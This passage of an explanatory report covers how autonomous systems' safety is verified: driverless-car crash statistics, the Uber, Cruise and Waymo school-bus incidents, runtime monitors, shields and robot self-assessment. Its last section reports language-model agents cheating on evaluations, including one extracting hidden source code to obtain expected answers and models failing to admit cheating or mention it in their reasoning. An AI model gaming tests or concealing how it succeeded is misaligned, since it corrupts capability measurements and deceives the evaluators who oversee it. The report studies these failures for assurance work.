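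The figure has hardly changed since. NHTSA (2026) estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, which gives 272 million miles. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which gives 294 million. Half-year figures can mislead, since the rate for the first half of 2025 was 1.05, lower than for the whole year. As human drivers become safer, a driverless car has to drive further to show that it matches them.

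Any death during the test makes it longer. At the 2025 rate, the distances for 95% confidence are:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million |
| 1 | 431 million |
| 2 | 572 million |
| 3 | 705 million |

Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate within 20% of the true rate would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are more common than deaths. Police reports recorded 77 per 100 million miles in 2013, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car matches human drivers. But real cars will have some injury crashes during the test, so they would need more miles than that. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about either deaths or injuries.

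### Prior evidence and software updates

The 3/n rule uses only the miles driven. An assessor usually knows more, for example from simulations or from proofs about a simple backup system that stops the car. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible value of p before the test, and updates those probabilities with the result.

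Choosing the prior is difficult because hardly anyone can defend a probability for every possible value of p. When a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends strongly on this choice. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor makes only a partial statement, such as "I am 90% confident that p is at most ε". The method then finds the least favourable prior consistent with that statement.

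If the test produces no deaths, that prior has only two possibilities. Either p is exactly ε, with probability θ, or it is just above the limit that the assessor wants to establish. Take a limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and let ε be a hundredth of that:

1. With θ = 90%, the odds that the car meets the limit are 9 to 1 before it drives at all.
2. For 95% confidence, the odds have to reach 19 to 1.
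3. Each clean mile multiplies the odds by (1 − ε)/(1 − p), which is barely more than 1. Raising them from 9 to 19 takes 69 million miles.
4. With θ = 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9, and reaching 19 to 1 takes 476 million miles.

A strong prior cuts the test to a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, and a weak one makes it much longer. The two methods agree when θ is about 50%. But this example assumes 90% confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, which would be hard to justify for a car that depends on a camera network. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on simple safety systems without learned components, which engineers can verify by conventional methods.

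The method also penalises failures heavily. After one death, it requires 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, even with θ = 90%. A Bayesian calculation that initially treats all values of p as equally likely requires 1.15 billion miles.

All these calculations assume that p stays the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes a message from Lorenzo Strigini, one of Zhao's co-authors, which states that this requires both the system and the way people use it to stay the same. A software update changes the system, and no company would go without updates for the 12.5 years the test would take. Retraining a network can give it new weak points, as the trials with robot arms showed, so strictly the count of clean miles returns to zero with every new version.

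Zhao and colleagues let an assessor carry some of the old miles over. The assessor states a second number, φ, which is the confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles that it needed with θ = 90%. The new version then needs:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
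| 80% | about 170 million |

One percentage point of doubt adds 19 million miles to the driving required. At 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the assessor had 90% confidence in the old version's engineering before it drove at all and has no such direct confidence in the new one. More driving by the old version can even increase the miles the new one needs. In the least favourable prior, the remaining doubt is that the old version was nearly perfect and the new one isn't, and an extremely long clean record makes it more believable that the old one was nearly perfect.

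The same mathematics applies when a car moves to new conditions. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that has driven in winter and will now drive in summer, when there is less bad weather. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, even though the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. They leave software updates to future work.

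The records also need enough detail to distinguish different kinds of error. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions, four of them wrong. A wrong decision may be a needless intervention or a missed danger. If the log doesn't distinguish them, the number of missed dangers could be anywhere from zero to four, and the 95% upper limit on their rate anywhere from 6 to 18 per 100,000 decisions. The paper shows that assessors can make dangerously optimistic claims even when they try to use such logs cautiously. Even a detailed log leaves some doubt, because if the monitor brakes and nothing happens, someone has to reconstruct whether braking was necessary.

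### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

The largest record that anyone has compared with human driving comes from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, with the rest in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance:

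| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

(The counts follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals cover chance variation in Waymo's crashes and treat the human rates as exact.)

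The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, whereas human drivers would have had 404. The reduction was smaller for rear-end injury crashes, with 88 instead of 169, so these now make up almost half of Waymo's total.

Waymo built the human benchmark in several steps:

1. It took police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways.
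2. It gave more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most, because dense areas have more crashes.
3. It raised the number of human injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them never reach the police.
4. It counted crashed vehicles and not crashes. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would have made human drivers look almost twice as safe.

Without the third step, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction falls from 82% to about 74%. The other two outcomes in the table don't use this correction. The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, although Waymo's researchers have found that human crash rates are higher late at night.

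Waymo's own staff made the comparison, but they have published the method in peer-reviewed journals and the crash reports are public, so others can repeat the calculation. Earlier editions covered far fewer miles, but the result has been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites the edition at 7.1 million miles, which found 80% fewer injury crashes.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, independently reviewed federal reports of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% met that standard, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's rate of crashes worth reporting to the police was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and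 its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

The second figure almost matches Waymo's own. The IIHS results vary by city, with a crash rate 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two comparisons don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and kinds of crash, but the gap is wide enough to need explaining.

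Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, lists other reservations about the IIHS study. The average human driver includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, whereas British law requires self-driving cars to be as safe as a careful and competent driver. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slower crashes do less harm. A larger share of Waymo's crashes also happened in the dark, but that may be because its cars do more of their driving then, not because they are worse at it. Other companies don't have to publish their mileage, so researchers can study which kinds of crash their cars have, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does, but not how often they crash.

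A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by the insurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, suggests that Waymo's newer cars explain little of its advantage over human drivers. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than human drivers of recent models.

The most important limitation for verification is that Waymo's crash record pools all software versions, because dividing the miles would leave too few for each. The record therefore shows how the service has performed so far, not whether the current software is safe. If a new version doubled the rate of serious crashes, the expected number in its first 10 million miles would rise only from about 0.1 to 0.2, which nobody would notice. Waymo relies on separate tests before each release. The record also reflects help from remote staff, whom the cars contact in confusing situations, so it doesn't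 measure the software alone.

### Whether the mileage settles anything about deaths

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the distance that the 3/n rule requires at the 2025 death rate, but that distance is enough only if nobody dies. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* reports three fatal collisions involving Waymo vehicles by August 2026. In two of them, a human driver ran into the back of an empty Waymo. In the third, a human driver reportedly hit a pedestrian, whose body was thrown against a Waymo. Nobody considered the Waymo at fault in any of the three.

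The 95% upper limit is about 2.9 per 100 million miles if all three count and 1.1 if none does, compared with a national rate of 1.10. Leaving them out isn't a fair comparison, however, because the national rate includes deaths in crashes where a driver was blameless. It also includes freeways and motorcycles, and it counts people killed, not vehicles in fatal crashes. A proper comparison needs a benchmark for fatal crashes on the streets where Waymo operates. Waymo has published one but says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

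So the record doesn't yet show whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths per mile. The large fall in serious crashes makes fewer deaths likely, since that category includes fatal crashes. But most serious crashes aren't fatal, and a system could prevent many injuries while causing a rare kind of fatal crash.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

Crash statistics count a collision without explaining it. Investigators can often work out which part of the system failed.

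On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report:

1. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour.
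2. Over the next few seconds, the software classified her as a vehicle, as an unknown object and as a bicycle, and changed its classification several times. With each change it stopped using her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path.
3. At 1.2 seconds, the software determined that a collision was imminent. A rule then suppressed braking for one second, because Uber wanted to avoid sudden stops for false alarms.
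4. At 0.2 seconds, the car sounded a warning and began to slow down gently. Its designers had ruled out emergency braking in cases where braking could no longer prevent the collision.
5. The operator, who had been looking at her phone, took the wheel just before the impact and braked just after it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The sensors worked, but the software failed to classify Herzberg consistently, so its predictions were wrong. Uber hadn't designed the system to expect pedestrians outside crossings, and this missing requirement led to both errors. This was a failure of validation, so even a successful proof that the software met its requirements would not have prevented her death.

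The braking rule made the outcome worse. The car was still about 23 metres from Herzberg when the software determined that a collision was imminent. Firm braking over that distance, at 7 metres per second squared, would have reduced the speed at impact to under 20 miles per hour. The rule worked as its designers intended. They had given up some protection against real dangers to reduce false alarms, and they relied on the operator to compensate.

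Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, reduced the crew from two operators to one, and rarely checked whether operators were watching the road. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Tate warned about this situation, in which a machine is safe only if a bored person stays alert.

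### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. Cruise's lawyers hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyse what followed, and published its findings in January 2024:

1. The Cruise car braked but hit the woman, ran over her and stopped.
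2. Its software wrongly concluded that something had hit the side of the car.
3. After a side impact, the software was supposed to move the car out of traffic, so the car began to pull over.
4. It dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to about 7 miles per hour, before it stopped again. She was seriously injured.

The perception software failed first. A camera on the car's side had the pedestrian's legs in view, but the software didn't keep track of her. The car then followed a rule to clear the road after a minor collision, and injured her a second time. That rule is reasonable if the software has located everyone nearby, but it had no exception for cases where the software had just lost track of a pedestrian. A human driver would have known that someone had been hit and would have got out to look.

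Cruise then recalled 950 cars to change the software. In its recall report to NHTSA, it estimated that a similar accident might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million driverless miles by then. At those rates, the chance of such an accident in 5 million miles is between 5% and 39%, so a clean record would have been poor evidence that the fault didn't exist. A simulated test with a person under the car could have exposed the fault in one run, but only if someone had thought to test that scenario.

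Cruise itself failed after the accident. It showed officials a video of the accident but didn't tell them about the dragging, and it left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report.

This matters for every crash record that companies compile from their own reports. If a report omits the dragging, the accident looks like one that a human driver caused and a driverless car couldn't avoid. A database would contain one injury crash either way, so comparing crash rates wouldn't reveal the difference.

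### Waymo and stopped school buses

The rule against passing a stopped school bus is about as simple as traffic rules get, and a model checker could quickly prove that a symbolic agent follows it. Waymo's cars nevertheless broke it many times:

1. In September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus that was letting children off. It then drove around the front of the bus and along its other side, past the extended stop arm. Waymo said that the bus had partly blocked a driveway and that the car couldn't see the lights or the stop arm.
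2. In October, NHTSA opened an investigation. It thought that there had probably been other cases, because Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week.
3. In November, the school district in Austin, whose buses carry cameras, told Waymo that it had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year. At least five came after Waymo said that it had updated its software.
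4. In December, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles for a software fix that it had already installed. The district recorded further violations after the fix.
5. In January 2026, the NTSB opened its own investigation. According to its preliminary report, one car stopped for a bus that month and asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past.

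No single component explains all of these. In Atlanta, by Waymo's account, the car didn't perceive the signals. But it could have waited when it couldn't see the signals on a school bus, so its rule for acting under uncertainty was also at fault. In the January case, the car acted on its belief that the signals were off, as a proof about beliefs would guarantee, but that belief was false and had come from a person. For most of the Austin violations, the public accounts don't make clear whether the software misread the bus or chose the wrong action. Waymo itself released a fix that didn't fully work, and the evidence came from the school district's cameras.

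Nobody reported an injury in these cases, so they don't appear among Waymo's injury crashes. The same fleet had far fewer injuries than human drivers, but it repeatedly broke a rule that protects children. Violations that end without harm don't appear in mileage and crash counts, so someone has to look for them. A district without cameras on its buses might not have found any.

The count of violations also leaves out how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars met in Austin that autumn. The number could be a thousand or fifty thousand, and without it nobody can calculate the probability of a violation per encounter or compare it with that of human drivers, many of whom also pass stopped school buses.

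Because the rule is clearly worded, anyone who watches a video from a bus can usually tell within seconds whether the car broke the law. Confirming that a fix works is much harder. By the 3/n rule, showing that the new software passes fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000 requires about 3,000 encounters without a violation, in representative light, traffic and street layouts. If Waymo updates the software again before collecting them, it needs either a new series of encounters or a good reason to believe the new version is no worse.

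## Monitoring and self-assessment during operation

Confirming a software fix can take thousands of encounters with stopped school buses, and the fix needs confirming again after every update. Engineers can reduce this testing by moving part of the assurance into operation. They can put a rule in a small separate component that stays the same when they retrain the rest of the car's software. They can also have the system estimate its chance of success as it works, so that it can stop or call for help before it fails.

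### A simple fallback for a complex controller

Engineers call the first arrangement runtime assurance. It works like this:

1. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, proposes an action.
2. A monitor calculates whether the system could still avoid a violation after taking that action.
3. If it could, the system takes the action. Otherwise a simple, trusted controller takes over.

The monitor has to look ahead because a car can't stop instantly. Suppose a taxi is driving at 10 metres per second (about 22 miles per hour) towards a stopped school bus, and the monitor checks a new proposal every half second. Let v be the taxi's speed, a the proposed acceleration, T the time between checks and b the deceleration when the trusted controller brakes. The monitor accepts the proposal if the distance d to the stopping point satisfies

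d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

The first two terms give the distance that the taxi covers before the next check, and the last gives its braking distance after that. With b at 5 metres per second squared and 16 metres to go:

1. Accelerating at 2 metres per second squared would require 5.25 + 12.1 = 17.35 metres, so the monitor would reject it.
2. Holding the same speed requires 5 + 10 = 15 metres, so the monitor accepts it.
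3. Half a second later, 11 metres remain. Holding speed again would require 15, so the trusted controller brakes. It needs 10 metres and stops the taxi with one to spare.

To verify that the taxi stops, engineers have to check the inequality, its inputs, the switch and the brakes, but not the neural network that proposes the actions, so they can retrain that network without repeating the checks.

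However, the value of b rests on an assumption about the road. If the road is wet and the taxi can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it will still be doing about 13 miles per hour when it reaches the stopping point. The monitor therefore has to use the weakest braking the taxi might have. With b at 3, the monitor would take over whenever holding speed would leave the taxi less than about 22 metres to stop, even on a dry road.

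The trusted controller must also be safe in every situation where it can take over. A Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian during a fallback manoeuvre meant to clear the road.

Aviation already uses runtime assurance. F-16 fighters have an automatic system that prevents them from flying into the ground. It continually calculates a recovery manoeuvre, compares the path with a stored terrain map, and takes over only when the pilot is about to lose the last chance to pull up. Here the complex controller is the pilot, who may have blacked out. The standards body ASTM International's standard practice F3269 describes how to use the same arrangement to limit the behaviour of aircraft with complex functions.

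### Shields for reinforcement learning

A program that learns by trial and error has to try bad actions to discover that they are bad, so it needs protection during training as well as afterwards. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, provide this with a "shield", a monitor that software builds automatically from a safety rule and a rough model of the environment. The software treats operation as a game between the two:

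1. At each turn, the environment does anything that the model allows, and the system replies with an action.
2. The software marks every state that breaks the rule.
3. It also marks every state from which the environment could force the system into a marked state. It repeats this step until it finds no more.
4. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state.

The worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. When the valve is open, water enters at 1 to 2 litres per second. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, whether the valve is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds.

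Opening the valve at 94 litres could add 6 litres before it can close again, which would fill the tank, so the shield allows opening only up to 93. Closing it at 3 litres could empty the tank, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4. Within these limits, the program can learn to save energy without anyone having to model how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The game for this small problem already has 602 states.

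A shield can give the learning program a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe choice after the program makes it. Replacement also works with a finished policy that engineers can't change. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a replacement shield for neural networks, and *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) is a more recent paper on shields.

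If the shield replaces actions, it has to stay on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues note that even a program punished for unsafe choices may still make them when training ends. In another version, the program receives the reward for the replacement action as if it had chosen it, so it never has to learn to avoid the unsafe one. Evidence about the shielded system therefore doesn't apply to the program alone, which may be dangerous if the shield fails.

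Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shielded system obeys the rule as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. If the environment does something else, the system counts as having won the game, whatever happens next. For example, if a leak drains the tank at 2 litres per second, the shield still lets the valve close at 4 litres, and the tank is empty two seconds later.

The shield provably blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. This minimises interference for a given model, but a rougher model fits more environments, so the shield blocks more actions.

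### The cost to the task

Runtime assurance can guarantee that a system obeys a prohibition if the monitor's inputs and model are right, but it can't ensure that a taxi reaches its destination, and false alarms make that less likely. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 12,000 checks in a 20-minute trip. If it wrongly detects a stopped bus in one check out of 10,000, and these errors are independent, about 70% of trips will include at least one needless intervention. Engineers therefore have to measure the taxi's success rate with the monitor switched on.

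For competence, a monitor would need to predict whether the task will succeed. Several groups have tried to build systems that do this.

### Predicting success from design assumptions

Every robot's software relies on assumptions, such as that the camera image is clear and the wheels drive straight. Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, use these assumptions to predict whether a robot will finish its task on time. The designers write a checker for each assumption they can identify, and a few more that measure progress, such as average speed. The robot then makes its prediction as follows:

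1. Its planner estimates how much longer the task would take if every assumption held.
2. The robot compares the current readings of its checkers with readings from earlier runs and picks out the most similar ones.
3. For each of these, it looks up how the time that the earlier run still needed compared with the planner's estimate. If the run took twice as long as planned, the ratio η is 2.
4. It calculates a finishing time from each ratio: time so far + η × planned time remaining.
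5. The predicted probability of success is the share of these finishing times that meet the deadline, with more weight for more similar readings.

Suppose a robot has been driving for 60 seconds, estimates that it needs another 100 and has a deadline of 220. The three most similar readings have ratios of 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. These give finishing times of 180, 210 and 260 seconds. The first two meet the deadline, so the probability of success is 0.5 + 0.3, or 80%.

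Cao and colleagues tested the method on three tasks:

| Task | Runs for training | Runs for testing | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot drives to its charger | 82, in two mazes | 82, in two other mazes | Camera noise and distortion, wheel speed and drift |
| Simulated robot crosses a grid | 1,650 | 1,500 | Differences between the real grid and the one the robot assumes |
| Real robot arm arranges nine blocks | 30 | 30 | Camera settings and starting positions |

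In the driving task, runs with more violated assumptions took longer, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89 in the four mazes. By halfway through the allowed time, the predictions separated successes from failures well in all three tasks. This happened much earlier for driving and for the blocks, where an overhead camera showed the whole scene from the start. The robot on the grid had to move around before it could discover a wall in the wrong place.

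The assumption checkers warned earlier than the progress checkers. When the researchers added camera noise 60 seconds into a drive, the prediction based on assumptions fell at once, while the one based on progress stayed high for much longer because the robot had been doing well until then.

### Checking the prediction

A robot's prediction can also be wrong, so Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, trained a second model to estimate whether the first one is right. It uses four inputs:

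- how far the current readings are from the most similar ones in the training data
- how confident the first prediction is
- how much of the predicted total time has passed
- how much of the task the robot has completed

The results below use two measures. The ranking score is the probability that a model gives a higher value to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies.

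| Question and model | Driving: ranking | Driving: calibration error | Blocks: ranking | Blocks: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the robot succeed? | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| The same, with more training data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| The same, with rescaled probabilities | 0.911 | 0.7% | 0.774 | 1.8% |
| Is the first prediction right? | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

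For the real robot arm, the first model's probabilities were off by about 24 percentage points on average. Rescaling them almost removed this error but didn't improve the ranking of runs, because rescaling hardly changes their order. Good calibration alone can be nearly useless. A robot that succeeds in 70% of its runs and predicts a 70% chance of success every time is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't help an operator decide which runs to stop.

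Cao and colleagues present the last row as a large improvement in self-assessment. However, the rise from 0.774 to 0.948 means that the second model can usually tell which of the first model's predictions to distrust, not that the robot became that much better at predicting success. This is still useful to an operator, but the researchers leave combining the two models to future work.

The 13,844 samples from the arm also provide less evidence than that many independent samples would, because they are moments from about 60 runs, and moments from the same run have much in common.

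Leaving the first model's confidence out of the second model barely lowered its ranking score for the blocks, from 0.948 to 0.941. Leaving out the distance from the training data lowered it to 0.912. The unfamiliarity of the situation was therefore a better indicator of a prediction's reliability than the first model's confidence.

### Machine self-confidence

Israelsen and colleagues break a machine's confidence into five factors: whether its goals match the user's, whether its model of the world is accurate, how good its planner is, what outcomes it expects, and how well it has performed in the past. They give detailed methods for calculating the planner and expected-outcome factors.

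To assess expected outcomes, the truck simulates the delivery many times using its own model and scores each result. An evaluator sets the lowest acceptable score. Let U be the average amount by which results exceed that score, counting results below it as zero, and let L be the average shortfall, counting results above it as zero. In its simplest form, the truck's confidence is

(U − L)/(U + L)

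This confidence score ranges from −1 (the system always falls short) to 1 (it never does). On one road network, 10,000 simulated deliveries gave a negative score because the motorcycle gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck reached its customer. The truck was following the best possible plan for that network, so the low confidence reflected the difficulty of the task, not a poor planner.

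Confidence depends on how far results fall above or below the acceptable score, as well as how often, so it is not the probability of an acceptable result. Suppose half the results are 25 points above the acceptable score and half are 5 points below. U is then 12.5 and L is 2.5, so confidence is 0.67, even though the truck falls short half the time. Israelsen and colleagues also describe a version that considers only how often results are acceptable, which suits tasks that either succeed or fail.

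The truck assesses its planner by comparing it with a slower, trusted one. Running the trusted planner before every delivery would take too long, so a pair of neural networks, trained on 341 random road networks, predicts how well the trusted planner would do. In a separate test that compared planners directly, looking 9 moves ahead was enough on a road network with 13 junctions. On one with 45 junctions, planners that looked 7 or 10 moves ahead did much worse than one that looked 25 ahead. Confidence in a planner that is justified on a small road network may therefore not be justified on a larger one.

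These confidence reports can help people decide when to use a machine. In one study, 255 participants recruited online looked at maps and decided whether to authorise or cancel simulated deliveries. Those who received both reports completed more deliveries on average than those in the other groups.

### Failure detectors for learned policies

Assumption checkers suit robots whose software has separate parts for mapping, planning and control. A neural network that turns camera images directly into movements has no list of assumptions to check. Failure detectors for such a network therefore often use its own signals, such as its internal activations or how abruptly its planned movements change from one moment to the next.

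The detector turns these signals into a score and raises an alarm if the score is too high. A statistical method called conformal prediction can set the threshold using only successful runs:

1. Testers record 99 successful runs and note the highest score in each.
2. They set the threshold at the fifth-highest of these 99 numbers.
3. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking.
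4. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

This holds however complicated the network is, but it limits only false alarms. The detector may still miss most failures, for example if a policy moves just as smoothly towards the wrong object as towards the right one. Testers need runs that fail to find out how many it misses. The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same, so the 5% no longer applies when the weather changes.

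### Self-assessment in unfamiliar conditions

A learned self-assessment is least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, which is when a system most needs it to be accurate. Cao, Gautam and colleagues showed this in a simulated driving test by damaging the robot's wheels after 60 seconds, so badly that it drove in circles. The checkers detected that assumptions no longer held, but the robot kept predicting success for a long time. The drift was more than twice as strong as any in the training data, so the most similar earlier runs had milder drift.

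The second model might have helped, because it accounts for distance from the training data. But its published tests used the same general kinds of camera and wheel faults as its training, so they don't show how it would handle damage this severe.

In another test, a person moved each block away just before the robot arm could grasp it. The prediction based on assumptions remained optimistic for the full minute of interference, because the checker for moving objects didn't work properly and the training data contained no such interference. The prediction based on progress turned pessimistic after 30 to 40 seconds, because the robot was getting nothing done.

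The doughnut truck has the same weakness. Israelsen and colleagues imagine that high fuel prices lead the gang to stop chasing the truck and wait in ambush at places that are hard to escape. If the truck's model doesn't include ambushes, its simulations won't either, and its confidence will stay high. They suggest recalculating confidence whenever the truck observes something very unlikely under its model. This should reveal the problem when the gang behaves strangely in plain view, but not when the truck hasn't seen the gang yet.

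A detector's average performance can hide this problem. Suppose a taxi makes 100,000 trips, of which 1,000 take place in unfamiliar conditions:

| Conditions | Trips | Failures | Share detected in time | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 99,000 | 990 (1%) | 95% | about 50 |
| Unfamiliar | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 20% | 400 |

The detector catches 70% of all failures, and almost nine in ten of the failures it misses occur on the 1% of trips in unfamiliar conditions. Testers who tried it only in ordinary conditions would have measured a detection rate of 95%.

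Verifying a self-assessment is therefore a separate competence problem. The monitor in the braking example needed one inequality, but the assumption checkers and predictor for the simulated driving robot took over 2,700 lines of code. The software that drove the robot took about 1,100. The checking and prediction code might still be worth writing, but engineers can't treat it as a simple, trusted component.

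The test with the blocks suggests that combining checks based on different information would be a partial remedy. Counting completed moves revealed the problem even though the checker for moving objects had failed. A monitor for the school-bus rule will miss the same buses as the taxi if it relies on the same camera network. A second detector with a different kind of sensor would probably miss some of them too, for instance when a lorry hides the bus, but low sun wouldn't blind it in the same way.

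## Evidence from language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step towards a goal, such as running a command, opening a web page or sending an email. Its skill and its respect for limits both come from training, and the same neural network holds both. It has no separate component with written rules, like those that researchers have examined in robots using model checkers, whose properties could be proved. The view that ethical behaviour is easier to verify than competence relies heavily on such components. For these agents, competence might be easier to verify, because people can watch an agent solve a problem but can't watch it refrain from every action it should avoid.

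### How METR measures competence

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures an agent's competence at software work by its time horizon. The 50% time horizon is the length of task that the agent completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. It isn't the time for which the agent can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*:

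1. Skilled people do software tasks that take them anywhere from a few seconds to many hours, and METR records their times.
2. The agent attempts the same tasks, usually several times each, and METR scores each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the scores.

The curve amounts to this formula for the odds of success:

p(t)/(1 − p(t)) = (h/t)<sup>k</sup>

Here t is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task, p(t) is the agent's probability of success, and k determines how quickly this probability falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so h is called the 50% time horizon.

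The horizon is much shorter at a success rate of 80%, where the odds are 4 to 1. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These estimates imply that k is about 0.58, so halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5. If the same curve held up to a success rate of 99%, the horizon at that rate would be about seven seconds.

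The seven-second figure is only a rough estimate, because a curve with two parameters can't fit every length of task equally well, and at such high success rates a few badly worded tasks would distort the result. But the calculation shows that a 50% horizon is of little use to an operator who needs a task done 99 times in 100. Task length is also only one of the conditions that affect success, so an agent may do well on one hour-long task and always fail another.

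### When cheating decides the score

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and got three very different answers. The model often cheated, which for METR means exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR treats such attempts:

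| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several long tasks, which do most to determine where the curve crosses 50%. Counting it as success gives a figure far beyond the range in which METR trusts its own tasks. The usual method isn't clearly right either, because an agent that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. By that method, Sol is roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol wasn't far ahead of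 other leading models. (OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve METR's post, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.)

Here the agent's conduct invalidated a measurement of its competence. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it. The models didn't reliably admit this when asked, and they often didn't mention it in their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. Evaluators therefore need to check how an agent achieved a success before treating it as proof of a capability.

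### Consistency across repeated runs

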